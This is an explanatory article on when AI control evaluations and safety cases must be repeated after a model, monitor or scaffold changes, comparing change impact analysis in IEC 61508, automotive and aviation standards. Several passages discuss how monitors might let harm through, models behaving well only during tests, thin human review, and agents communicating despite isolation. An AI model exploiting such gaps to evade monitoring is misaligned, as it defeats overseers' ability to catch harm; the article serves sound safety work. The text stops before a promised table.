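# When AI control evaluations must be repeated after a model or its surrounding system changes

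## What a control evaluation shows, and for which system

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would stop it from causing serious harm if it were trying to. Developers run these tests because they now let AI models write software, run experiments and operate computers with little supervision, and they cannot yet tell reliably whether a model has the aims they meant to give it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests of a model's aims recently failed to distinguish commercial models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, that is, to pursue goals their developers did not intend. A control evaluation does not depend on knowing the model's aims, because the testers assume that the model is hostile and measure whether the safeguards stop it.

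The result of a control evaluation applies to the system that was tested. Developers keep changing that system by installing a newer model, rewriting a prompt, adding a tool, or running ten times as many copies. After each change, somebody has to decide whether the old result still applies or to repeat the evaluation.

### The parts of the system and the test

The model under suspicion is the untrusted model. It is usually the developer's most capable model, which is why the developer wants to use it and why its misbehaviour would matter. It works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and permissions and lets it act in many steps. People usually call the model and scaffold together an AI agent. A monitor, which may be another AI model or an ordinary program, reviews the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. Developers call the monitor trusted if they assume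 it does not work against them.

The scaffold is easy to overlook. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, reports that a model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. This finding concerns misuse by people, not a model with its own aims, but it is a reason to test the model and scaffold together.

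The safeguards listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* include monitoring, human approval for consequential actions, limits on access to sensitive resources and the ability to shut down a deployment. It describes a control evaluation as a game in which a blue team builds the safeguards and a red team designs models that try to cause harm despite them. Because the red team chooses the harmful behaviour, evaluators don't have to wait to see whether the model would misbehave on its own.

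Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, add a judge. In their procedure, the red team names a way the model could do unacceptable harm and proposes a test for it. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. If the judge decides that the harm is serious enough and the test good enough, the red team runs the test. If the safeguards fail, the blue team repairs them and a new round begins. The developer may deploy the system once the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept. Nobody had tried this procedure extensively when the paper proposed it. After deployment, the red team can still propose a new line of attack, and the judge can then pause the system. Changing a component gives much the same reason to reopen the evaluation, since the safeguards in use are no longer quite the ones the judge accepted.

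Developers can use the result in a safety case. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI*, following a British defence standard, defines a safety case as roughly a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a specific application in a specific environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) accordingly includes scope, the conditions under which the argument is valid, as one of a safety case's four components, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. In the paper's example, the developer allows for a year of improvements in scaffolding and prompting and for some further training of the model. If changes exceed those limits, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

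### An invented coding agent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day. A monitor gives each task a suspicion score, and people review the most suspicious 1%, or 100 tasks a day. Separately, the company has decided that at most 1% of seriously harmful attempts may get past its safeguards. Before launch, a red team used the agent to make 300 such attempts, and none got past the safeguards.

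The miss rate is the share of seriously harmful attempts that the safeguards fail to stop. With no failures in 300 attempts, the company can be 95% confident that its miss rate is no higher than 1%, which just meets the limit. The safety margin, the distance between this upper bound and the limit, is close to zero.

The result is that at most 1% of attempts go unstopped in the baseline configuration, provided the attempts are no better than the red team's. The baseline configuration is the exact versions and settings of all the components at the time of the test. It includes the model, the monitor, the prompts, the tools and permissions, the daily number of tasks and the rule for choosing what people review. UK AISI also wants the safety case to specify the limits on the red team, such as whether its members may try again after a failure.

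The 95% covers only the luck involved in drawing 300 attempts. It makes no allowance for a red team that was too weak or for tasks that were unlike the real ones. Those possibilities enter as assumptions, and five of them matter most:

1. The red team is at least as able as the untrusted model at getting harm past the safeguards.
2. The monitor is not working against its developer.
3. The test tasks are no harder to attack than the real ones.
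4. Agents in real use are as isolated from one another as they were in the test.
5. The reviewers have the same capacity as in the test, in time and attention as well as numbers.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, gives a shorter list of requirements for a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and must not leak sensitive information. Its argument needs a red team that draws out the model's full ability to leak data, safeguards that are at least as effective in deployment as in the test, and developers who extrapolate cautiously from the measured performance to the real risk. Items 2 to 5 above mostly spell out the second requirement. Balesni and colleagues add a condition outside the test, that nobody steals the model and runs it without its safeguards.

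### How firm the assumptions are

The assumption that the red team is more capable than the model matters most and is probably the hardest to support. If the red team is weaker, its failure is poor evidence that the model would fail. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show that the assumption holds, and they were unsure whether it could hold at all for sufficiently capable models. They still found it plausible in 2024, partly because a red team can learn from a failed attempt and try again, whereas a model that fails in real use will probably get caught. The red team may also know the company's security arrangements, have tools that the model lacks, and get help from weaker AI models that the company trusts. Several of these advantages come from access rather than skill, so a developer can eliminate one by changing a permission.

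A red team inside the company also has a reason not to look very hard, because a serious finding can delay a release. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying its members partly according to the flaws they find, or bringing in outsiders. More generally, UK AISI says a failed search for flaws is trustworthy evidence only if there is also an argument that the searchers were capable and had good incentives.

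*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) handles human attackers in a similar way. Its red team gets at least the access and information that novice attackers would have, may retry as often as it likes within reason, and can try the easiest targets first, so that the result errs on the side of caution. The parallel is limited because the untrusted model usually gets somewhat more capable with each release, while the abilities of human novices stay fairly constant.

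Control evaluations also largely assume that the monitor can be trusted. Singapore AISI says the unverified alignment of AI systems that oversee other AI systems is a core research gap, and that it is growing as companies use AI for more of their own safety oversight. In the invented example, 300 attempts would probably expose an incompetent monitor, but not necessarily one that scores honestly during tests and lets certain things through afterwards.

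A developer can hardly run a deliberately hostile model on its real systems, so the red team works on stand-in tasks. In *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research describes once believing that a control evaluation could take a red team, the safeguards and some computing power and produce a reliable bound on risk. The researcher gave up that belief after working through a whole argument and finding that every step relied on assumptions. For example, the test tasks might be useless if real models would pursue strategies over longer periods than any test can simulate. The researcher expects such arguments to keep relying on judgement calls, because running decisive experiments on every point is not practical. On that view, the company measured its 1% on the stand-in tasks, and applying the figure to real work is a judgement, though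 perhaps a well-founded one.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers do not currently disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor. A miss rate measured on monitored tasks provides no evidence about agents that run unmonitored.

Isolation can fail without anybody deciding to change it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were communicating with one another, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Testing agents one at a time can understate what they could do by pooling what they know. Communication also undercuts one of the red team's supposed advantages, since a group of agents may learn from one member's failure.

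Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers of AI output grow less vigilant over time, especially when the work is routine and nothing has gone wrong for a while. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in business use, shows how much a small decline could matter. It compares 496 policies for deciding which cases an agent may settle alone and which go to a person. When the assumed success rate of human review drops from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that need review rises by 23 percentage points, to about 76%, and 311 of the 496 policies end up sending every case to a person. These figures concern ordinary errors and should not be applied to sabotage. But the results of control evaluations seem likely to depend on reviewer performance too, because in both settings the final check is a person whose performance the developer has assumed.

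Real review capacity is also far smaller than in the invented example, where people do 700 reviews a week and see 1% of the company's work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. They estimate that people there review about 0.0001% of agent activity, or less. For OpenAI, they estimate that people review between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of these runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to people for review. Many of those conversations came from OpenAI's own red-teaming.

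At Anthropic, the monitor's flags go through automated filters and AI-written summaries before a person reads 50 transcripts. In a process like this, the assumption about reviewers is partly an assumption about additional AI models, and a control evaluation that stops at the monitor's flag leaves most of the process untested.

### Verification, validation and re-acceptance

Suppose the company now installs a newer version of its coding model. Its engineers can check that the monitor still scores every task and that the 100 most suspicious tasks still reach a reviewer. This is verification, which means checking that a system does what its specification requires. These checks may well pass, since nobody has changed the monitoring.

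Validation is the check that the system is fit for its purpose, which here means that the safeguards keep the miss rate within 1% in the company's actual work. The evidence for that came from 300 attempts with the old model. If the new model is better at hiding harmful code, the miss rate can exceed 1% even when the monitor scores every task exactly as specified. Revalidation is showing again, after a change, that the system meets its safety requirements in its intended use.

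Re-acceptance is a decision by a responsible person or body, based on the evidence, that the changed system may go into use. In the usual process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes a safety case, somebody else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator makes the go/no-go decision. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior people still make such decisions at frontier AI companies. They might accept the new coding model without 300 fresh attempts if they had a good argument that the old result still applies, or they might reject it even after a successful test, for instance because the margin is so thin.

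In older industries, such decisions come up at fairly predictable times. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026) write that in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, the justification for a system is largely settled once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements, and it stays settled until the next design change or certification cycle. They argue that AI developers cannot count on freezing the configuration in this way. Behaviour changes with prompts, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and the scaffold, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not be told when that model changes.

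Few of these changes would undermine all five assumptions at once. A new coding model puts the red team's advantage in doubt but may not affect the reviewers. Doubling the workload could affect the reviewers without changing the red team's advantage. When a component changes, evaluators should therefore ask which assumptions still hold, and on what evidence.

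## Change impact analysis in safety standards

Engineers who build railway signals, car brakes and aircraft controls use change impact analysis to decide which safety evidence remains valid after a change. They identify which parts of a system, and which pieces of its safety evidence, a proposed change would affect. Many industries take their rules for this from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as the controller that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high.

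*Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* (Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues) compares the definitions in several standards. Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines impact analysis as determining the effect that a change to one function or component will have on others in the same system and on other systems. The analysis therefore has to cover unchanged components too.

### The procedure under IEC 61508

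Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, requires an impact analysis at three stages. The certification firm exida quotes the wording for the first two. Under clause 7.1.2.9, if a team has to revise something from an earlier phase during software development, it must work out which modules the revision affects and which earlier activities to repeat. Clause 7.5.2.6 requires that any change made while testing the hardware and software together be followed by an analysis of all the affected modules and the checks that need repeating.

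Clause 7.8 gives the fullest procedure, for modifying software that is already in service. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a checklist that helps assessors judge whether a company has followed the procedure. The company in the invented example could follow clause 7.8 when it replaces its coding model, although IEC 61508 was not written for companies that run coding agents.

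The change impact analysis would start with a written change request that gives the reasons for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. An ordinary upgrade ticket would probably leave out the hazards. If the reason for a model upgrade were better performance on long tasks, the request would also have to list sabotaged code as a hazard.

The impact analysis comes next. It must identify the area of the software that will change, the documents that need updating and every development phase the change affects, and the company must be able to trace the analysis back to the request. exida suggests questions for this step, including which other functions the change might affect and whether any safety-critical modules are among them. An authorized person then approves or rejects the modification.

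The analysis must also name the phase the team has to return to. Under IEC 61508, software passes through phases such as safety requirements, validation planning, design, coding, integration and validation. The team goes back to the earliest phase the change affects and repeats the work from there. A programming error sends the team back to coding, but a wrong requirement sends it much further back because the design, code and tests were all based on it. For the coding company, a broken connection between the agent and the monitor would be a coding problem. But if the new model could do a kind of harm the red team had never considered, the company would have to start again from its list of hazards. Much of the work a change requires depends on which phase the team chooses, so a team short of time has a reason to pick a late one.

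Under the checklist, the team re-verifies the changed modules and any others the change affects, revalidates the complete system, and runs regression tests, which are old tests rerun to check whether the change has broken something that used to work. How much the company must revalidate depends on the system's safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 that rises with the amount of risk the system must remove.

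Regression tests take little effort because they already exist, but that also limits what they can detect. If the company replayed its red team's 300 attempts, it would learn whether the monitor still catches them, but not whether it catches harmful code that only the new model can write.

The record of the modification includes the request, the analysis, the version history, any departures from normal operation and the new test data. The company must also be able to rebuild earlier baselines, and its version control must cover the tools as well as the product. Even a change to the optimisation settings of a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) counts as a significant modification, and engineers must go through the whole procedure for it.

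Re-acceptance is the last step, and it depends heavily on the written analysis. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, which covers industrial safety systems, recommends that one competent person or team write the analysis and an independent one review and approve it. Myklebust and colleagues describe this written analysis as one of the main inputs for the assessor or certification body. They know of products that reached the market months or years late, or were never approved, because it was inadequate.

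IEC 61508 does not explain how to do a change impact analysis. The IEC has separate standards for several other kinds of safety analysis but none for this one. Myklebust and colleagues see an advantage in this, since developers and assessors can agree on what each case needs, but they add that it leaves companies new to the field "totally in the dark". They advise following the recorded links from the changed item to the code, manuals, tests and earlier safety analyses that depend on it, and assessing the risks of both making the change and doing nothing. They expect the analysis to be extremely difficult and costly without good records of those links.

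### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles and adds a distinction between changes and modifications. In the 2011 edition, which Myklebust and colleagues quote, a "change" happens during the life of an item (a vehicle function such as braking), while a "modification" creates a new item from an existing one. For example, fixing a fault in a brake controller is a change, but using that controller as the starting point for next year's car is a modification.

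A manufacturer that modifies an item uses the impact analysis to tailor the safety lifecycle by deciding which of the standard's activities it must carry out for the new item. The current edition of the part on safety management (ISO, 2018) has separate clauses for the impact analysis of a whole item and for the reuse of an existing element. *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development*, a paper by the chip-design company Synopsys, explains that the analysis of a reused element must confirm that the element meets the safety requirements in its new operating context. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* has steps for changes much like those of IEC 61508, from the request through analysis and evaluation to implementation and documentation.

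A new frontier model could count as either a change or a modification. The company may keep the same product name, monitor and reviewers, which makes the new model look like a change. But the model itself is new and may come from a separate training run. Treating it as a modification seems safer, because the company then has to justify each piece of old evidence it wants to keep. If the company treats it as a change, the old evidence is likely to stand until somebody objects.

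In aviation, the procedure depends first on whether the software will change. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes an acceptable but not mandatory method for software that the agency approved under earlier versions of DO-178C, the industry's guidelines for airborne software. A company that wants to reuse such software unchanged reviews its service history and any open problem reports that could affect safety in the new installation, and checks that the original approval was for software of sufficient criticality. If these checks find no problems, the original approval can serve for the new installation. If the company does change the software, it must analyse the extent and effects of the changes and determine what verification they need.

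The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what a change impact analysis covers. The company first identifies the released baseline it will build on. It then considers changes to tools, processors, interfaces and configuration data, "especially when activating or deactivating functions", along with any components that the change affects but does not alter. An AI developer could use most of this list unchanged.

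ARP4754B, a guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, has a category for elements that a change affects but does not modify. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the analysis labels each element as new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected, and the label determines how much assurance work the element needs. When the coding company installs its new model, the monitor belongs in the affected category because it is unmodified but now has to judge code from a different model.

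### Two accidents

Unmodified software from Ariane 4 caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. Less than a minute after launch, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. One routine, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

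The original engineers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected because they judged that physical limits or a large safety margin ruled out an overflow. They were right for Ariane 4, but the partners in the Ariane 5 project had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the reference system, so those requirements gave nobody a reason to recheck that judgment.

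If an impact analysis had treated the trajectory as a change, the team would have returned to the requirements phase and, from there, to the three unprotected variables. The board found that testing the unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but the project had considered the unit already qualified and used a simulation in place of the real one in the system tests. Aviation's use of service history would not have helped much on its own, because the software's excellent record came from flights that never produced the dangerous values.

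Boeing changed the MCAS function itself on the 737 MAX. This part of the flight control software could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and limited each activation to about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

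Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major" in its hazard assessment, two grades below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it. Indonesia's transport safety committee, which investigated the first crash, found that the stabiliser had never moved the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator tests for that assessment. The Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the increase. Key FAA certification engineers told the Inspector General's staff that they had not known about the increase.

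Identifying the earliest phase affected would have caught this. A fourfold increase in what a function can do to an aircraft calls for a return to the hazard assessment, with simulator tests at the new limit. Re-acceptance also failed, because some of the people who had to judge the aircraft did not know what had changed. It is less clear whether repeating the assessment would have been enough. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots' responses were wrong, even though those assumptions followed the industry guidelines of the time. A team that repeated the assessment with the same assumptions could have reached the same rating.

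### How well the practice works

The largest study of everyday practice is more than ten years old. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) collected 97 valid responses between November 2013 and January 2014 from people who provide, check or request safety evidence. Together, the respondents came from 16 fields, most commonly aerospace, and had worked in 28 countries and with 47 safety standards. Most had at least five years or five projects of experience. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the sample was not random. People who volunteer for a survey on impact analysis may work for companies that take it more seriously than most.

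Much of the analysis was manual, which meant reading documents and asking colleagues. The survey asked about 14 types of evidence. About 32% of those who answered for source code described the analysis as fully manual, compared with 56% for safety cases and 68% for specifications of assumptions and operating conditions, the highest figure. Control evaluations depend most on these specifications, and De la Vara and colleagues point out that poor management of changes to them led to the Ariane 5 accident.

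Respondents named 98 different tools, including Word and Excel, yet half of the respondents had found tool support insufficient in most or all of their projects. Almost as many often had trouble estimating how much effort a change would take. More worryingly, 72% had found it difficult in at least some of their projects to determine how a change would affect the system's safety, and only 4 of 90 had never had this difficulty. Experience made little difference, with an average correlation of −0.19 between experience and the frequency of problems.

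In the survey, 29% of respondents also said that changes had affected safety cases in few or none of their projects. This is surprising because a safety case refers to many other documents and so is likely to need frequent revision. There are harmless explanations, such as teams making most of their changes before they write the safety case, but De la Vara and colleagues think that many practitioners may not be managing changes to safety cases adequately.

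For the case study *Practitioners’ Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a maker of industrial control systems. The product dated back to the 1980s and had more than a million lines of code. Before committing a change, developers had to fill in a template that covered, among other things, which documents to revise and which tests to run. They did this about once a week on average, and it took each of them an estimated 50 to 100 hours a year.

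The engineers' estimates of how long a typical analysis takes ranged from five minutes to a day or two. Some of this spread comes from whether they counted the time spent understanding the fault, which they would need to do to repair it even without a template. Some of it may reflect how carefully they did the work. One senior developer said that even a quick analysis takes an hour or two "if you fill it in honestly, without copy-paste". Engineers, especially in the Swedish team, found it hard to stay motivated or to persuade colleagues that the analysis was worth doing.

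The engineers found the affected source code more easily than the affected requirements, documents and tests. Tests that a change affects only indirectly were especially hard to identify. One engineer's main difficulty was trusting the answers, because there was no way to evaluate them: "I am the judge." Borg and colleagues present these as preliminary results from a single company, but the results are consistent with the survey. Both studies concern systems that people had designed and documented and whose code they could read.

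### When the component is a trained network

Change impact analysis assumes that engineers can trace a change through a known design. In ordinary software, they can trace requirements to the design, then to modules and their tests. When a programmer edits one module, engineers can re-examine only that module and those that exchange data with it, because unedited code that receives the same inputs normally behaves as it did before.

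Retraining a neural network adjusts a very large number of weights together, and no document connects particular weights to particular requirements. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that engineers cannot determine whether a typical machine-learning model fulfils its safety requirements by inspecting it or by using formal methods, a kind of mathematical proof. If a developer retrains such a model, engineers have to treat the whole network as affected and cannot safely exempt any of its behaviour from retesting. They can still trace changes through the software around the model, such as the code that sends tasks to the monitor or the permissions that limit the agent.

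ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second also needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody knows of adequate methods for the third. Retraining would not normally move a network into an easier class, since the new version is as hard to inspect as the old one. A technical report contains no binding requirements, and the responsible committees have been working on ISO/IEC TS 22440 to supply them.

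Skoglund and colleagues explain that, for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the model inside it, while ISO 26262 continues to apply to the rest of the vehicle function, including software that only prepares the model's inputs. The model includes its weights, so a retrained network is a different model even if its architecture stays the same. Engineers may have to revise the safety requirements during development if the model cannot meet them, and they continue to gather evidence once the vehicle is on the road.

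Skoglund and colleagues apply this to a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. They warn that the training data reflect only the conditions under which they were collected, so the manufacturer has to keep checking, while the cars are in use, that the assumptions made in training still hold. As with Ariane 5, an earlier result can stop being valid even though the component hasn't changed.

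Users of IEC 61508 have already had to deal with components that are too complicated to trace. A company that adopts a new version of a software tool may rely on evidence from the previous version if, among other things, the new one is unlikely to contain new faults. The 61508 Association's checklist warns against assuming this for complex tools such as compilers. One remedy it describes is to take an application the company built with the old compiler, rebuild it with the new one, run the same tests on both builds and compare the results.

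An AI developer could compare two models on the same tasks in much the same way, but the comparison would provide weaker evidence. Two compilers should produce programs that do the same thing, so any unexplained difference is a warning. A new model is supposed to behave differently from the old one, so somebody has to decide which differences matter for safety. Control evaluations are also designed on the assumption that a model might deliberately behave well during the test, which isn't a concern with compilers.

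Relying less on the network also limits retesting. In the battery example, a simple conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. Engineers call this arrangement a safety cage. They can assign the strictest requirements to the monitor, whose design they can trace, and in principle retrain the network without repeating all the safety work. Skoglund and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to intervene for every type of failure in the complex component, which here is the network. Otherwise that component keeps some of the responsibility for safety.

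Control evaluations use a similar arrangement, with the untrusted model inside the cage, but they meet that condition less easily because a hostile model, unlike a battery estimator, might look for gaps in its monitor. The monitor may also be a trained network, which has the same tracing problems.

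## Tracing a change to the evidence it affects

Engineers cannot trace a change through a trained network, but they can record which version of the network each test used. Methods for keeping a safety case valid after a change depend on such records, which let engineers find the items of evidence that the change has put in doubt and check or redo only those.

### Input lists

The simplest method compares version numbers. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) proposed labelling each item of evidence with the inputs that produced it and their versions. If any input now has a newer version, the evidence is out of date and engineers should treat it as suspect.

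Their example is software that estimates how much fuel a heavy road vehicle has left. Running out is dangerous because the engine also powers the steering and brakes. The software had five threads, which take turns on one processor, and an analysis had found that they could not block one another or loop forever without making progress. Suppose an engineer merges two threads to simplify the design and records the new architecture as version 1.1. The engineer may be thinking only about those two threads, but the version check flags the analysis of all five, because that analysis lists the older architecture as an input.

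The same check works on claims that refer to a version of the design, such as a claim about a thread that no longer exists. Jaradat and Graydon note that programmers have long used this idea in make, a tool that rebuilds the parts of a program whose source files have changed. They had not yet implemented or tested the idea for safety cases.

Some inputs are the results of earlier work. A laboratory test may establish how often a component fails, a failure analysis may use that rate to study the effects of a failure, and an accident analysis may use those effects to calculate the chance of an accident. The accident analysis lists only the failure analysis as an input. If engineers record the inputs to each analysis, a program can trace the accident analysis back to the laboratory test.

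The company in the invented example would need this extension. Suppose it tested its reviewers on tasks that the old monitor had flagged. The input list for that trial includes the tasks but not the monitor, so replacing the monitor would trigger no warning unless the program also looked up where the tasks came from.

Later methods use more than version numbers. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes *GSN-IA*, an algorithm that takes the old system, the new system and a record of their differences. It follows the links from the system to the safety case and marks each element of the safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse.

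A check that only compares versions flags too much, because a new version may differ only in ways that don't matter to the evidence. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an existing method in which people inspect the flagged elements to remove false positives. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, try to automate part of that step by writing each item of evidence as a measurable quantity or a formula. They applied the idea to a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The safety case assumes that braking for an obstacle that isn't there is harmless, because the vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance. With this assumption written as a formula, engineers can put in another factory's figures and check whether it still holds. They also tag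 each formula with terms such as "braking distance", so that a database search finds every item a change might affect.

Cheng and colleagues suggest also repeating some of the original tests with any of these methods, because the argument itself may have gaps. Sometimes people have to rework the argument because its old structure no longer fits. For example, if a developer replaces a network that detects objects with one that labels every part of an image, the new network can fail in different ways. Developers can use an input list to identify outdated evidence, but not to find hazards that nobody considered when writing the safety case.

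### Safety contracts

If engineers follow every link from one small change, they can end up re-examining most of the safety case. A safety contract is meant to prevent this by stating what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. If the changed component still meets its guarantee and the assumptions hold, engineers do not need to re-examine the parts that rely on it.

Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, calculates how much a component may change before the system exceeds its limit. The method starts from a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. For each component, engineers find the smallest increase in failure probability that would push the whole system over the limit, then divide it by the current probability to get the component's sensitivity. They write the highest acceptable probability into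 the contract as the guarantee.

Suppose the coding company's monitor misses 0.4% of harmful attempts, and the reviewers wrongly approve 0.4% of those it flags. Together they let through about 0.8%. The limit is 1%, so the monitor's miss rate could rise to about 0.6%, and the company could write that figure into the monitor's contract. It could then replace the monitor without repeating the reviewers' trial, provided the new monitor missed no more than 0.6% and did not make the reviewers' work harder.

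The company has almost no safety margin, so allowing for almost any drop in the monitor's performance would break the limit. A contract can accommodate a change only if someone has built in a safety margin beforehand, usually through more testing or stronger safeguards.

In a control evaluation, the monitor's contract has to assume that the untrusted model is no better at hiding harm than the red team was, and a new untrusted model can make that assumption false. Contracts work better for fixed limits. A permission system that blocks every write to a customer database gives much the same guarantee whichever model is used, as long as the block has no flaw.

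*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) extends contracts to AI agents whose models or tools may change while the agents are running. It proves that any finite sequence of changes leaves the system safe, in the paper's formal sense, if each change preserves the contract. The paper calls this section "assumption plumbing", which seems fair because the hard part is showing that a particular new model preserves the contract.

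### A pattern for systems that keep changing

Research on AI agents has paid little attention to how long evidence stays valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating such systems by their main concern, and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on validity over time. One person screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount of research rather than its quality, but the gap is large. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI tools may select, summarise or even produce some of the evidence for a safety case, so the problem is not limited to systems that keep changing.

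Lee and colleagues offer a reusable outline, the continuous-evolution pattern, for the safety case of a system that changes often. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a named update. Three arguments support the claim:

- The developer made the update under a formal change-control procedure, with a way to roll it back.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests compared with the previous version or an alternative system.
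- Safety measurements taken in use stay within limits that the developer declared in advance.

The developer also keeps an audit trail of the revalidation and approval. Every item of evidence has a date and an automatic link to earlier versions.

The pattern's main advantage is that somebody has to defend each update as a separate claim. However, its comparison between versions is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the coding company repeats its 300 attempts after an update and three get past the safeguards. The difference between three failures and none is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the company could report no significant decline. But the upper bound on its miss rate would have risen from 1% to about 2.6%, far above its limit. Smaller tests make this problem worse, because a significant decline is harder to find with fewer red-team attempts.

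Lee and colleagues provide a better test in another of their patterns, for systems that can only be judged against an existing one. The developer must show, with stated confidence, that any decline is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The coding company could use that test for its updates too, but it would also need to keep its absolute limit of 1%, because even a small decline could push a barely acceptable system over that limit.

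### A register of evidence validity

The pattern does not specify which items of evidence a given update affects. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, addresses this with an Evidence Validity Register. For each item of evidence, the register records the claim it supports, the configuration the testers used, the date, an owner, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. It also lists each component the evidence depends on and whether that dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral.

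When a component changes, somebody classes the change as a patch, a minor change or a major change. The grade of the dependency and the size of the change together determine what happens to the evidence:

| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

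"No effect" means the company only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until the test is rerun, although it can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim.

Srivastava adds six rules:

1. Only declared dependencies count. If a record declares none, any change larger than a patch sends the evidence for retesting.
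2. A claim whose evidence becomes invalid goes back to "unresolved". If the evidence needs a retest, the claim stands until the deadline, but the company cannot use it to give the system more authority.
3. If an authorisation depends on evidence that needs a retest or has become invalid, the person or body that granted it must review it. The register only reports that a decision is due.
4. An authorisation cannot outlast the earliest expiry date of the evidence behind it.
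5. A supported claim about a serious consequence needs at least one entry in the register, and expired evidence cannot support it.
6. The register does not add up patches. Each organisation should set its own limit on how much change may accumulate.

The fourth rule covers evidence that becomes outdated even if nobody changes the system. How quickly this happens is largely guesswork. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that a stable classifier might keep its approval for years, while an AI agent in a shifting market might need recertifying within weeks. For the systems that need the closest monitoring, Srivastava proposes an illustrative default of authorisations lasting at most 90 days.

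Srivastava reports no empirical validation of any part of the method. The worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A major change to the agent's model invalidates the evidence that a server blocks refunds over the limit, but leaves another of the four items of evidence untouched. Srivastava chose the dependencies to reproduce a table of results already published in the method's specification, so the example shows only that the rules give definite answers. Srivastava also lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost. None directly concerns whether the register marks the right evidence after a real change, which is what a company would most need to know before relying on it.

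### A monitor update at the coding company

Suppose the coding company keeps a register like this and wants to update its monitor. The table below lists five items of evidence from its control evaluation. The dependencies are invented, and the last two columns follow from Srivastava's defaults.

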